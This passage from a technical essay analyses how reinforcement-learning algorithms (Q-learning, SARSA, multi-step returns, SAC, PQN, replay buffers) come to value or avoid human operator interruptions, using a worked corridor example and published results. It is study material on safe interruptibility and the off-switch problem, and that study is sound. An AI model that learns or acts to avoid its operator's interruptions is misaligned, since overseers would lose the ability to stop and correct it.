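The last stopping probability is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, because the agent can stop itself only when the operator has not already stopped it.

The agent in the second row takes the detour because of its own exploration rate, ε, though an observer might conclude that it had learned to avoid the operator. If the operator intervened in 10% of states instead of 2%, the agent would still value entering the corridor at 0.740. If ε fell to 0.01, that value would rise to 0.995³⁰ = 0.860 and the agent would prefer the corridor, however often the operator stopped it there. The agent's preference switches at an ε of about 0.015.

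This version would also keep its distance from the cliff in Sutton and Barto's grid, because its own random moves could take it over the edge. It would not keep its distance because of a motor fault that replaced the same share of its actions, provided the data recorded the executed actions. In this setting, averaging over the agent's own policy lets the agent allow for its own random moves without learning to avoid its supervisor. If exploration fades to zero, the second row becomes the same as the first.

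### Expected SARSA in deep learning

Deep reinforcement learning has mostly used the greedy version. The deep Q-network (DQN) and many of its descendants combine Q-learning's maximum with a neural network. *ES-C51* (Tandon, Vamplew and Foale, 2025) describes Expected SARSA as underexplored in distributional reinforcement learning, where algorithms estimate a probability distribution over returns instead of just the average. It builds on C51, a distributional relative of DQN, and responds to the researchers' concern that the greedy action changes too easily. Earlier work had found that a single update to a DQN changes the greedy action in around 10% of states, and each change can shift the target abruptly even when the old and new actions have almost the same expected value.

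Their version, ES-C51, averages over a softmax policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. The agent stores its past transitions and trains on random samples of them. For each sample, the algorithm computes the next-action probabilities from its latest stable copy of the network, so the target doesn't depend on which action the agent took next.

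The researchers compared ES-C51 with a version of C51 that explored the same way but kept the greedy target. They used ten Atari games, each in a deterministic and a random variant, and two simple control tasks, with ten runs per algorithm on each. ES-C51 had the higher average reward at the end of training in 16 of the 22 environments. The difference in reward ranged from −5% to +44% in the deterministic environments and from −36% to +24% in the random ones, so the advantage was much less reliable in random environments.

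None of these environments had an operator, but the target's form shows how ES-C51 would respond to one. The target averages over the agent's own policy, so it includes exploration but not later overrides. Its sensitivity to exploration disappears during training, because the temperature falls from 1 to 0.01 over the first three-quarters. At a temperature of 1, an agent in the corridor would stop itself at least 27% of the time in every state, and entering would be worth almost nothing. At 0.01, it would almost never stop itself, and entering would be worth 1.00.

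Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for robot control, has a similar structure. It takes S, A, R and S′ from an old transition but draws the next action from the actor's current policy:

SAC: R + γ · [Q(S′, A′) − τ · log π(A′ | S′)], with A′ drawn from the current π

(In practice, Q here is the lower of two networks' estimates, which guards against overestimation.) A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities, such as the torque on a joint, so SAC can't list them all to average over and draws a single action instead. This makes it a form of virtual SARSA. If an operator stopped the robot in S′ when the transition was recorded, that stop does not enter the target.

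SAC includes the term −τ · log π, a bonus for unpredictable behaviour that is larger when the chosen action was unlikely. This bonus encourages the agent to keep exploring, and it can outweigh the reward lost to mistakes that exploration causes.

The corridor has only two actions, so we can calculate the effect exactly. At SAC's fixed point, the policy is a softmax, and the value of a state is τ · log of the sum of e^(Q/τ) over its actions. Set τ to 0.218, which makes the agent stop itself 1% of the time in state 30. There, "go on" contributes 99 to the sum and "stop" contributes 1, so the state is worth 0.218 × log 100 = 1.002. Each state further back adds another 1 to the sum. In state 1 the sum is 129, and entering is worth

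0.218 × log 129 = 1.058

Without an operator, the agent would reach the end of the corridor on 99/129 (76.7%) of its trips. The expected reward for entering is therefore 0.767, less than the detour's 0.8, but SAC's bonus for unpredictability raises the value to 1.058. The agent enters about three times out of four. An operator who stopped it in 2% of states would cut the expected reward to 0.419 but leave SAC's value at 1.058.

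## What do multi-step returns let back in?

Expected SARSA and its relatives use one-step targets, which contain a single later choice, the action in S′. The designer decides whose probabilities to use for that action. Many practical agents use targets that span several steps of recorded experience and so contain several later choices. These agents usually take most of those choices from the record, regardless of who made them. As a result, an agent built on Q-learning can respond to interruptions that one-step Q-learning would ignore.

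### From one reward to several

Suppose the agent takes A₀ in S₀, receives R₁ and arrives in S₁. One-step Q-learning estimates everything after that first reward:

R₁ + γ · maxₐ Q(S₁, a)

The algorithm could instead wait for a second reward before it estimates the rest:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ² · maxₐ Q(S₂, a)

The agent had to act in S₁ to get R₂, so both R₂ and S₂ depend on A₁, the action executed there. Continuing to n rewards gives the uncorrected n-step return:

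R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿ · maxₐ Q(Sₙ, a)

As in the one-step case, the first action needs no correction, and the last term does not depend on what the agent did in Sₙ. But the target also includes the consequences of the n − 1 actions the agent executed in between, A₁ to Aₙ₋₁, exactly as they happened. "Uncorrected" means that the algorithm does not adjust for the chance that the target policy would have acted differently.

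In the corridor with n = 3, the target for entering depends on what happened in states 1 and 2 and on the current estimate for state 3. If the operator stops the agent in state 1 or 2, the episode ends without a reward and the target is 0. If the operator stops it in state 3, the target is the same as if nobody had intervened.

### Which policy does the target evaluate?

In *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019) wrote that it was "not clear" which policy's values n-step Q-learning estimates when n is above 1. In *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning*, Rowland, Dabney and Munos (2020) showed that, for a fixed target policy, the estimates converge to the values of a policy that changes over time. After the first action, this policy repeatedly follows the behaviour policy for n − 1 steps and then the target policy for one step.

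The cycle comes from bootstrapping. Each target covers n − 1 recorded choices, then one choice by the target policy, and uses an estimate for the rest. At the fixed point, that estimate is itself an average of such targets, so it covers the same sequence of choices again. This repeats until the end of the episode.

In the corridor, the greedy policy always selects "go on". With n = 3, the operator's stops therefore count in states 1 and 2 but not 3, in states 4 and 5 but not 6, and so on. They count in 20 of the 30 states, and entering is worth

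0.98²⁰ = 0.668

This is less than 0.8, so the agent takes the detour, as a SARSA agent would. One-step Q-learning would enter. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

| n | States where stops count | Value of entering, q = 0.02 | Value of entering, q = 0.01 | Fewest trips to learn about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 31 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.739 | 0.860 | 16 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.668 | 0.818 | 11 |
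| 5 | 24 | 0.616 | 0.786 | 7 |
| 10 | 27 | 0.580 | 0.762 | 4 |
| 31 or more | 30 | 0.545 | 0.740 | 1 |

The last column assumes a table whose values start at zero and a step size of 1. The final reward then moves back n states per completed trip, which is the main reason to use a large n.

If the operator intervenes in only 1% of states, the 3-step agent values entering at 0.818 and goes in, while a SARSA agent values it at 0.740 and takes the detour. With n = 4, stops count in 23 states, which lowers the n-step agent's value to 0.794, and it switches to the detour. Raising n from 3 to 4 to speed up learning would therefore also teach the agent to avoid the operator.

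The intermediate values are hard to defend as estimates of anything a designer would want to know. At q = 0.02, entering earns 0.545 while the operator stays and 1.00 after the operator leaves, so an estimate of 0.668 is wrong in both situations. The same problem arises if a motor fault causes the stops, because the agent accounts for the fault in only two-thirds of the places where it could occur.

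Whether an n-step target ignores an interruption depends on whether it bootstraps in the state where the interruption happens. Suppose the operator stops the agent only in state 15, on half of its visits. Counting from the junction, the 3-step target bootstraps in every third state, including 15, so entering is worth 1.00. If the operator moves to state 16, the value drops to 0.50. SARSA gives 0.50 in both cases, and one-step Q-learning gives 1.00. The effect is probably less sharp in a deep agent, because a neural network shares its estimates between similar states. Rainbow ignored the off-switch in the gridworld test, but other agents with multi-step returns may not.

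Multi-step returns also undo a useful property of Expected SARSA. De Asis, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Step Reinforcement Learning*, describe an n-step version that takes every action from the record except the last, which it averages over the target policy. Let the operator again stop the agent in 2% of states while the agent's own exploration stops it in 1%. One-step Expected SARSA, averaging over the agent's own policy, values entering at 0.740 however often the operator intervenes. With n = 3, the executed actions count in 20 states and the agent's own policy in the other 10:

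0.9702²⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.494

Without the operator, this value would also be 0.740, so the 3-step agent is sensitive to both the operator and its own exploration.

### Why leave the return uncorrected?

A standard correction multiplies the later parts of the return by importance ratios, where each ratio is the target policy's probability of an executed action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of it. This makes the targets correct on average, but individual targets can vary widely. Suppose the behaviour policy picks between two actions with equal probability and the target policy always picks the first. Each matching action doubles the weight, and a single mismatch sets it to zero. A 10-step return has nine actions after the first, so on average one record in 512 gives the bootstrapped value a weight of 512, and the other 511 give it a weight of zero.

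Rowland and colleagues explain the choice as a trade-off between three quantities. Fixed-point bias is the distance between the values that the updates would reach with unlimited data and the true values of the target policy. The contraction rate is the largest share of the distance to the fixed point that can remain after an average update, so a lower rate means faster learning. Variance measures how much individual targets scatter around their average. The expected error after an update is at most

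√variance + contraction rate × current distance from the fixed point + bias

Lengthening an uncorrected return from one step to n steps lowers the contraction rate from γ to γⁿ. With a discount of 0.99, up to 99% of the distance to the fixed point can remain after a one-step update, but only 90% after a 10-step update. However, the longer return also introduces bias. In the corridor, this bias is the same quantity as the sensitivity to interruptions. For entering with n = 3, both are 1.00 − 0.668 = 0.332.

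They also prove that, with limited data, no method can keep all three quantities small on every task. The conflict is worse when the target policy often reaches situations that are rare in the data.

Rainbow uses uncorrected returns, and so does R2D2, a descendant of DQN that gathers data with hundreds of copies of the agent at once. Rowland and colleagues attribute the strong results of such agents to an efficient trade-off, in which the agents accept some bias to gain speed without much variance. The best trade-off depends on the amount of data. On a 20-state chain, they tried to learn the optimal policy's values from an agent that moved at random. Long uncorrected returns gave the smallest errors early on, but less biased methods overtook them as data accumulated.

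Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton measured the practical benefit on mountain car, the hill-climbing task that van Hasselt also used. Each step gives a reward of −1, so an average return of −150 means about 150 steps per episode. They paired each of several targets with a small DQN-style network and trained each agent for 500 episodes, with 100 runs per setting.

Their first test compared one-step algorithms with and without importance ratios. SARSA averaged −308.9 without them and −829.3 with them. The ratios helped in the first 50 episodes, but the uncorrected version did better over training as a whole. In the next test, the researchers varied n for uncorrected Q-learning and for two methods that do allow for who chose the actions. These were tree backup, explained below, and Retrace, which caps the importance ratios:

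| n | Uncorrected Q-learning | Tree backup | Retrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −350.9 | −314.8 | −314.8 |
| 5 | −198.8 | −257.6 | −248.5 |
| 10 | −161.3 | −250.6 | −240.4 |
| 20 | −153.8 | −243.2 | −235.8 |

Uncorrected Q-learning started behind but gained far more from longer returns. Most of that gain came early in training. Over the last 50 episodes, the 20-step versions averaged −128.5, −129.5 and −137.3, in column order. Uncorrected returns were also less sensitive to tuning. When the researchers waited 2,000 steps instead of 500 between updates to the network copy that supplies the estimates, 20-step tree backup lost 145 points and 20-step Q-learning lost 9.

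This is good evidence that agents learn faster with uncorrected returns, but weak evidence that the bias in those returns is harmless. The recorded actions differed from the greedy ones only because the agents explored 10% of the time and had since updated their policies. A non-greedy action delays the car by a few steps, but an agent in the corridor loses the whole reward if it takes one.

### Averaging over many lengths

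A designer does not have to pick a single n. A λ-return averages the returns of every length, with weights that shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for each extra step. With λ = 0.7, the one-step return gets a weight of 0.3, the two-step return 0.21, the three-step return 0.147, and so on. The version that Peng and Williams introduced for Q-learning in the 1990s, known as Peng's Q(λ), has a compact form. If G₁ is the λ-return that starts from the next recorded action, the target is

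R₁ + γ · [(1 − λ) · maxₐ Q(S₁, a) + λ · G₁]

At each state along the way, the target puts weight 1 − λ on the highest estimated action value and λ on what was recorded next. With λ = 0 it is the one-step Q-learning target, and with λ = 1 it is the full recorded return.

*Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues, 2016) found that if these updates converged, they would not reach the optimal values unless the behaviour policy was always greedy. *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (Kozuno, Tang and colleagues, 2021) proved that they do converge when the behaviour policy stays fixed. The limit is the value of a policy that, at every step, follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the greedy policy otherwise.

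In the corridor with λ = 0.7, this mixed policy stops with probability 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 in each state, so entering is worth

0.986³⁰ = 0.655

The agent takes the detour, as it would for any λ above about 0.37. Sutton and Barto conjectured in 1998 that the limit would be a hybrid of the behaviour policy's values and the optimal values. A weighted average of the two values for entering would be 0.7 × 0.545 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.682. The true limit is lower because the algorithm mixes the policies at every step, and the effect of the stops compounds along the corridor.

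Averaging removes the dependence on position. If an operator stops the agent on half of its visits to a single corridor state, the value of entering the corridor falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, whichever state it is.

Kozuno and colleagues also show when the bias disappears. Peng's Q(λ) converges to an optimal policy if, after each update, the new behaviour policy is a mixture of the current greedy policy, with a weight of at least 1 − λ, and the previous behaviour policy. This helps explain why uncorrected methods work so well in practice, since an agent's behaviour usually follows its greedy policy closely as it learns. But the condition covers only departures from the greedy policy that fade, as exploration can. If an operator keeps stopping the agent in 2% of states, those stops remain in the behaviour policy however greedy the agent becomes, and the value of entering stays at 0.655.

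One of their experiments shows how a persistent influence on behaviour can affect what an agent learns. The agent descends a binary tree by going left or right at each level. The leftmost leaf gives a reward of 1, the rightmost gives 0.5, and the rest give nothing. The behaviour policy goes right 70% of the time and never changes, much like an operator with a fixed habit. In trees up to six levels deep, one-step learning and Retrace learned to reach the reward of 1. Peng's Q(λ) with λ = 1 did much worse as the trees grew deeper, because its values reflected the habit of going right. In still deeper trees, the other methods learned nothing, because the data rarely contained a full path to the reward and their targets passed information back too slowly. Peng's method with λ = 1 still learned to collect the 0.5.

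On simulated robots, where the behaviour policy changed along with the agent, Peng's Q(λ) consistently ranked first or second among the methods tested. Its advantage was clearer when rewards were rare.

### Cutting the return, or partly cutting it

Watkins, who introduced Q-learning in 1989, also proposed a multi-step version, Watkins' Q(λ), that has no such bias. It follows the record only until the first non-greedy action, then uses the highest estimated action value in that state in place of the rest. If the operator stops the agent in state 10 of the corridor, the target for entering uses the estimated value of going on from state 10 instead of the zero reward that followed the stop, so entering is worth 1.00 for any λ.

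But exploration also triggers the cut. An agent that often tries non-greedy actions rarely gets a long return, so it loses much of the speed that multi-step learning should provide.

Daley (2026), in *Gated Q-learning*, proposes a compromise. Gated Q(λ) gives the record a weight of λ after a greedy action and λ · χ after a non-greedy one, where the "gate" χ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting χ to 0 gives Watkins' method, and setting it to 1 gives Peng's. Daley proves that the values settle on those of a mixed policy that keeps each non-greedy action with λ · χ times its probability in the data and is otherwise greedy. With λ = 1 and χ = 0.45, this policy stops in 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.9% of corridor states, and entering is worth

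0.991³⁰ = 0.762

These settings come from Daley's experiment with a random walk, in which an agent starts in the middle of a line of 19 states and moves left or right at random. Reaching the left end gives a reward of −1, reaching the right end gives +1, and the discount is 0.99. The agent has to learn the optimal values from this random behaviour within 500 steps. Daley tried 21 values each for the step size, λ and χ, with 300 runs for each of the 9,261 combinations, and measured how fast the error shrank. The best combination, with λ = 1 and χ = 0.45, learned significantly faster than the best versions of Watkins' method (λ = 0.95) and Peng's (λ = 0.7). Any χ from 0.2 to 0.6 worked well.

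Daley chose the short training time because Watkins' method has no lasting bias and would catch up in a longer run. The study did not test neural networks or compare the gate with Retrace.

The random walk is also an unusually bad case for Watkins' method, since half of the actions are non-greedy. Daley's formula for the contraction rate shows how different the corridor is. The table below uses a discount of 0.99 for the last column only, and assumes that the operator's stops are the only non-greedy actions:

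| Method | Weight given to a recorded stop | Value of entering | Largest share of error left after an average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | 0 | 1.000 | 99% |
| Watkins' Q(λ), λ = 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 66% |
| Gated Q(λ), λ = 1, χ = 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.762 | 52% |
| Peng's Q(λ), λ = 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.762 | 98% |
| Peng's Q(λ), λ = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.655 | 97% |

Gated Q(λ) and Peng's method with λ lowered to 0.45 reach the same value for entering, but the gated version gets there far faster because it follows greedy actions without any loss. Watkins' method is nearly as fast as the gated one and is unaffected by the operator. In the random walk, the same formula gives 98% for Watkins' method with λ = 1. Cutting the return at non-greedy actions therefore slows learning a lot when the agent explores often, but only slightly when the only non-greedy actions are rare interruptions.

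A method can also follow the whole record and still ignore the operator. Harutyunyan and colleagues analyse one, naive Q(λ), which never cuts. At every later step, it adds the difference between the best estimate in that state and the estimate for the executed action. After a stop in state 10, this adds back the value of going on, so the fixed point for entering is again 1.00. However, they could guarantee convergence to the optimal values only for λ below (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is about 0.005 at a discount of 0.99. When they trained an agent to balance and steer a simulated bicycle, higher values of λ improved learning, but the estimates diverged if λ was too high for the amount of exploration.

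### Tree backup and Q(σ)

Tree backup extends Expected SARSA's average to every step of the return. In each later state, it follows the recorded action with a weight equal to the target policy's probability of that action, and it uses current estimates for all the others:

R₁ + γ · [π(A₁ | S₁) · G₁ + Σ π(a | S₁) · Q(S₁, a)], where the sum covers every action except A₁

Here G₁ is the same kind of return, starting from A₁. If the target policy is greedy, a recorded stop gets a weight of 0 and entering is worth 1.00. If the target policy is the agent's own, which stops 1% of the time, entering is worth 0.740. In both cases, the value doesn't depend on how often the operator intervenes, unlike with n-step Expected SARSA.

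De Asis and colleagues point out that tree backup works even when the behaviour policy is unknown or changes over time. This makes it suitable for data that includes human interventions, since operators seldom supply a probability for each one. But its weights shrink even when there is nothing to correct. For example, if the target policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and also produced the data, the weight on the record halves at every step and falls below a thousandth after ten steps.

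At each step, Q(σ) combines SARSA's target, which relies on the recorded action alone, with tree backup's average, giving them weights σ and 1 − σ, where σ is between 0 and 1. Its full off-policy form applies importance ratios to the SARSA part to remove the behaviour policy's influence. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton dropped these ratios after their first test because the algorithm did better without them. With a greedy target policy and no ratios, a recorded stop in the corridor gets a weight of σ. Entering the corridor is then worth 1.00 at σ = 0, 0.99³⁰ = 0.740 at σ = 0.5, and 0.545 at σ = 1.

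De Asis and colleagues got the best overall results by lowering σ from 1 towards 0 during training. They tested this on a random walk, a windy grid and a version of mountain car with a cliff, none of which had an operator or any other mismatch between the two policies. In the corridor, the same schedule without ratios would make the agent learn SARSA's low value at first and Q-learning's high one by the end, even though the operator's behaviour stayed the same.

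### A current example: PQN

Peng-style returns are common in deep reinforcement learning because an algorithm can compute them in a single backward pass through a recorded sequence, without using any probabilities. One recent agent that uses them is the parallelised Q-network (PQN), which *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a simpler alternative to DQN. PQN runs many copies of the environment at once and learns from the experience as it arrives, so it needs no store of old data. It also normalises the signals inside the network, which keeps learning stable. Gallici and colleagues report that PQN competes with Rainbow on Atari games and can train up to 50 times faster than DQN.

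*Hadamax Encoding* (2025), an Atari project that builds on PQN, gives the target explicitly. Like Peng's method, it weights the maximum by 1 − λ and the recorded return by λ, with no cut at exploratory actions. In the corridor, a tabular learner with this target and λ = 0.7 would value entering at 0.655.

Gallici and colleagues describe Q-learning as "inherently" off-policy and present PQN as a revival of off-policy Q-learning. That description fits the maximum in PQN's target, but PQN also learns from the current policy's own data, as on-policy algorithms do, and its λ-return depends partly on what that policy, or an operator overriding it, did next. The stability proof does not change this, because it concerns whether the estimates converge, not whose behaviour they describe. Someone relying on the off-policy label would expect PQN to enter the corridor, but with λ = 0.7 its target is higher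 for the detour.

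## What does learning from old data change?

PQN learns from experience as it arrives, but DQN, Rainbow and many related agents also learn from experience that may be a million steps old. They keep it in a replay buffer, a store of the agent's most recent transitions. Each transition records a state, the executed action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended there. At regular intervals, the algorithm draws a random batch of transitions and updates the network towards targets it calculates from that batch. Once the buffer is full, each new transition replaces the oldest one.

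*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons for learning from old data. The agent can learn from each transition several times, and random batches break up runs of similar neighbouring moments that can make a neural network's training unstable. The drawback is that the data come from many earlier versions of the agent, so the behaviour policy μ becomes a mixture of all those versions, together with any interruptions that occurred while they were acting.

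The effect of old data on the learned values depends on the update target. One-step Q-learning targets don't depend on later recorded actions, so old data change only which state-action pairs the algorithm updates and how often. Multi-step targets also depend on the later actions chosen by whichever version of the agent, or whichever operator, was in control at the time.

This reasoning assumes that the environment still responds to actions as it used to. If a robot's motor has worn and the same command now moves its leg a shorter distance, the old transitions contain the wrong next state, and even one-step targets will be wrong.

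### After the operator leaves

Suppose the operator used to stop the agent in 2% of corridor states but has now left, and half of the samples for each state date from before. One-step Q-learning still values entering at 1.00. A 3-step learner takes two choices from the record before each bootstrap. In the old half of the data, the agent gets through both states with probability 0.98² = 0.9604. In the new half, it always does. The average is 0.9802, and there are ten such pairs of states on the way to the final reward, so entering is worth

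0.9802¹⁰ = 0.819

SARSA can also learn from a buffer if each transition includes the next executed action. It then evaluates an average of the old and new behaviour, even though people usually call it on-policy:

| Share of samples from before the operator left | One-step Q-learning | 3-step Q-learning | SARSA with stored next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.668 | 0.545 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.740 | 0.635 |
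| 50% | 1.00 | 0.819 | 0.740 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.905 | 0.860 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The 3-step agent prefers the corridor once the share of old data falls below about 56%, and the SARSA agent does so below about 37%. But as before, an agent that takes the detour and has stopped exploring never learns that the interruptions have ended. Detour transitions gradually push the old corridor samples out of the buffer, and a tabular 3-step learner keeps its last value for entering the corridor, 0.668.

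### How old should the data be?

Enlarging a replay buffer usually increases both the amount of data and its age. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, varied the two separately. They measured a transition's age as the number of network updates since the agent collected it. DQN's standard buffer holds a million transitions, and the agent updates its network once every four steps, so the oldest transition in a full buffer is 250,000 updates old.

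"Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay" trained Rainbow on 14 Atari games, three times each. The standard setting was a buffer of a million transitions, with the oldest data coming from 250,000 updates ago. With the buffer size fixed, lowering the age limit to 25,000 updates improved the median score by 16.9%, while raising it to 2.5 million reduced the score by 56.8%. With the age limit fixed, a buffer ten times larger improved the score by 18.3%, and one ten times smaller reduced it by 70.0%. The agent therefore did best with plenty of fresh data. In two games with very rare rewards, however, agents with the largest buffer did worse when all their data came from recent policies.

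In practice, engineers often enlarge the buffer without changing anything else, which also makes the data older. When Fedus and colleagues did this, increasing the capacity from one million to ten million, Rainbow improved by 28.7% and DQN by only 0.1%. To find out why, they used 20 games to test the effect of adding each of Rainbow's extra components to DQN and removing each from Rainbow. The uncorrected 3-step return made the difference, since DQN benefited from a larger buffer once it had this component and Rainbow stopped benefiting without it. A larger buffer seems to help partly because its more varied data evens out the noise in multi-step returns. In support of this, the gains shrank when the researchers removed a source of randomness from the games.

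This result is awkward for anyone who wants an agent to ignore interruptions. The agents that gain most from a large buffer are those whose targets include old choices, and a buffer ten times larger keeps an operator's stops in the data for ten times as many steps. None of the games had an operator, so the scores measure the benefit of multi-step returns but not this drawback.

A designer can also keep a large buffer and sample recent transitions more often. Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, compared ways to do this on simulated humanoid robots. They scored each transition's recency from 0 for the oldest to 1 for the newest, so uniform sampling averages 0.5. Three other methods all averaged about 0.85, but their results differed:

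- A smooth preference for newer transitions, across the whole buffer of a million, made learning 12.9% more efficient than uniform sampling.
- Uniform sampling from only the newest 300,000 transitions made it 4.6% more efficient.
- A method that concentrated its samples most heavily made it 41.4% less efficient.

In a separate experiment, the smooth preference helped most when the agent replayed each transition only a few times.

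Both successful methods would also help the corridor agent adjust after the operator leaves. If corridor trips are spread evenly through the buffer and the older half dates from before the departure, the smooth preference draws only about 3.6% of samples from that half, and the 3-step learner values entering at 0.986 instead of 0.819. The 300,000-transition window draws no samples from that half, and the value is 1.00. Neither method helps while the operator is still there, because recent data contain the same proportion of stops as older data, so the value stays at 0.668.

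Fresh data are not always better when the agent's body changes. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated walking robot with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment from replayed data. They compared sampling from the full buffer with sampling from the newest 10,000 transitions, with five runs per condition:

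| Change to the robot | Average return, full buffer | Average return, newest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One actuator permanently disabled | 232 | 404 |
| Actuators repeatedly weaken and recover | 481 | 290 |
| None | 936 | 735 |

Whether discarding old data helps also depends on the size of the change. It helped when the actuators permanently lost half their strength, but hurt when they lost 40%. These changes alter what an action does, so old transitions are misleading even with one-step targets.

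A similar choice arises in algorithms that learn a policy directly. *Policy as Data* (2026) analyses one that trains its actor on stored data, and finds that a short window of data makes the estimates noisier, while a long one can bias them towards older policies. Some methods for training language models set a strict age limit on stored answers, and the method in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) discards any that exceed it.

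### Gaps in the data

Interruptions also affect which data the agent collects. Each stop ends a trip through the corridor, so the later states get fewer samples. If the operator has a 2% chance of stopping the agent at each state, 54.5% of trips reach the final reward. At 10%, only 4.2% do, and at 20%, about one trip in 800 does. In theory, one-step Q-learning reaches a value of 1.00 in all three cases, but it needs samples from the last state, which become very rare as interruptions increase.

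If the operator always stops the agent in state 15, the agent collects no new samples from beyond that point. If it learned the whole corridor before these stops began, the buffer still contains complete trips, so the algorithm can keep updating its estimates for the later states until new transitions replace those trips. After that, "go on" in state 15 no longer appears in the data, which breaks the condition that every state-action pair must keep appearing. A table would retain the last value, and entering would still be worth 1.00. In a neural network, however, updates for other states and actions also shift the estimate for "go on" in state 15, and no data remain to correct it. The estimate becomes an extrapolation, which may be too high or too low.

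In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied how badly such extrapolation can go wrong. They trained pairs of agents on Atari games using Double DQN, a variant of DQN. The active agent played the game. The passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order and differed only in its random initial weights. Passive agents generally performed far worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy policies disagreed in an average of more than 75% of states across 57 games. Their estimates tended to be similar for the actions the active agent preferred, but less similar for other actions, which were rare in the data.

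In a harder test, the researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original and kept training the copy on data the original generated. The copy only had to maintain its performance, but its scores fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The scores also fell when the researchers replaced Q-learning with SARSA, or trained the network directly on observed returns without bootstrapping. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause is how the network extrapolates to actions that rarely appear in the data. An agent that stored its values in a table instead of a network could avoid this error entirely, given enough data.

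An agent that learns from its own experience tries the actions it overestimates and discovers its mistake. When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the performance gap shrank substantially, and when half of it did, the gap disappeared.

An operator's override blocks this kind of correction. Rare, random interruptions are unlikely to cause a collapse like the ones in these experiments, because the agent still chooses most of the actions in its data. An operator who always intervenes in the same place is more of a problem, because the agent can never test its estimate for the blocked action.

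### A policy that keeps changing

Successive versions of a deep reinforcement learning agent often behave differently, which makes the age of the data matter more. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for a version of R2D2. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance had stopped improving, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states.

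The convergence theorems assume that the policy eventually settles, so for these agents a fixed point at best indicates where the values tend to go. Even a stored sequence that is only a few updates old may contain actions that the current greedy policy would not choose. This probably matters most where two actions have similar values. Schaul and colleagues found much less churn with an algorithm that widens the gaps between action values. In the corridor, where "go on" is worth far more than "stop", a well-trained network should rarely switch between them.

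Churn also acts as exploration. In many of the games, agents still learned well when the researchers turned off random moves after a short initial phase. But performance often collapsed if the agent also chose its actions with a copy of the network that changed only every 120,000 frames. An agent's behaviour can therefore keep varying even when its exploration rate is zero. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that changes in the value estimates cause changes in the policy, and vice versa.

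Replay is even harder for agents with a memory. R2D2's network carries an internal state from one step to the next, and stored sequences usually start mid-episode, so the algorithm needs an initial state for each one. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced R2D2, examined what happens when that state was saved by an older version of the network. One remedy is burn-in, in which the current network processes the first part of the sequence to rebuild its state before training on the rest.

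According to *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025), stored memories become steadily less accurate as the network changes. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) found that storing them worked no better than starting from a blank memory with burn-in. If an override happened shortly before the stored sequence begins, a blank memory contains no information about it, while a stored memory reflects how an older network processed it. Either way, the agent may train on a memory that differs from the one it would have after a real override.

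### Can an agent learn that it changes itself?

Multi-step targets capture some self-changes. In the original whisky grid, a 3-step return includes the two actions after the drink, so it reflects part of the harm from the agent's erratic behaviour. It captures almost none of an action's effect on the agent's later learning, because the return covers three steps and a standard DQN updates its network only once every four steps, so the policy usually stays the same throughout.

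The agent's policy can also affect its rewards directly. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If other drivers know that these cars always give way, they may cut in more often. The reward for driving cautiously then depends on the car's general policy as well as what it does at that moment.

One simple case is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. An agent can take one box or both, and a predictor has already filled the boxes according to the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the average reward is 10p for taking one box and 10p + 5 for taking both. Taking both boxes is therefore worth 5 more under any fixed policy. But an agent that always takes one box earns 10, while one that always takes both earns 5.

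Bell and colleagues prove that if Q-learning, SARSA or Expected SARSA settles on a policy here, that policy always takes both boxes. The proof assumes that the agent becomes greedy while still trying every action infinitely often. More generally, these algorithms can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one whose actions are all the best available given that the agent follows that policy. Sometimes they cannot settle at all, as in an example where Death goes to whichever of two cities it expects the agent to choose. The only ratifiable policy there is to pick a city at random with equal probability, which an ε-greedy agent never does once its exploration fades. These results are the same for the on-policy and off-policy algorithms because all three assign values to actions, not to whole policies.

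A replay buffer can temporarily reverse the comparison in Newcomb's problem. Suppose half of the data come from a version of the agent that took one box 90% of the time, and half from a version that did so 10% of the time. The average rewards in the buffer are

one box: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

both boxes: 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.8

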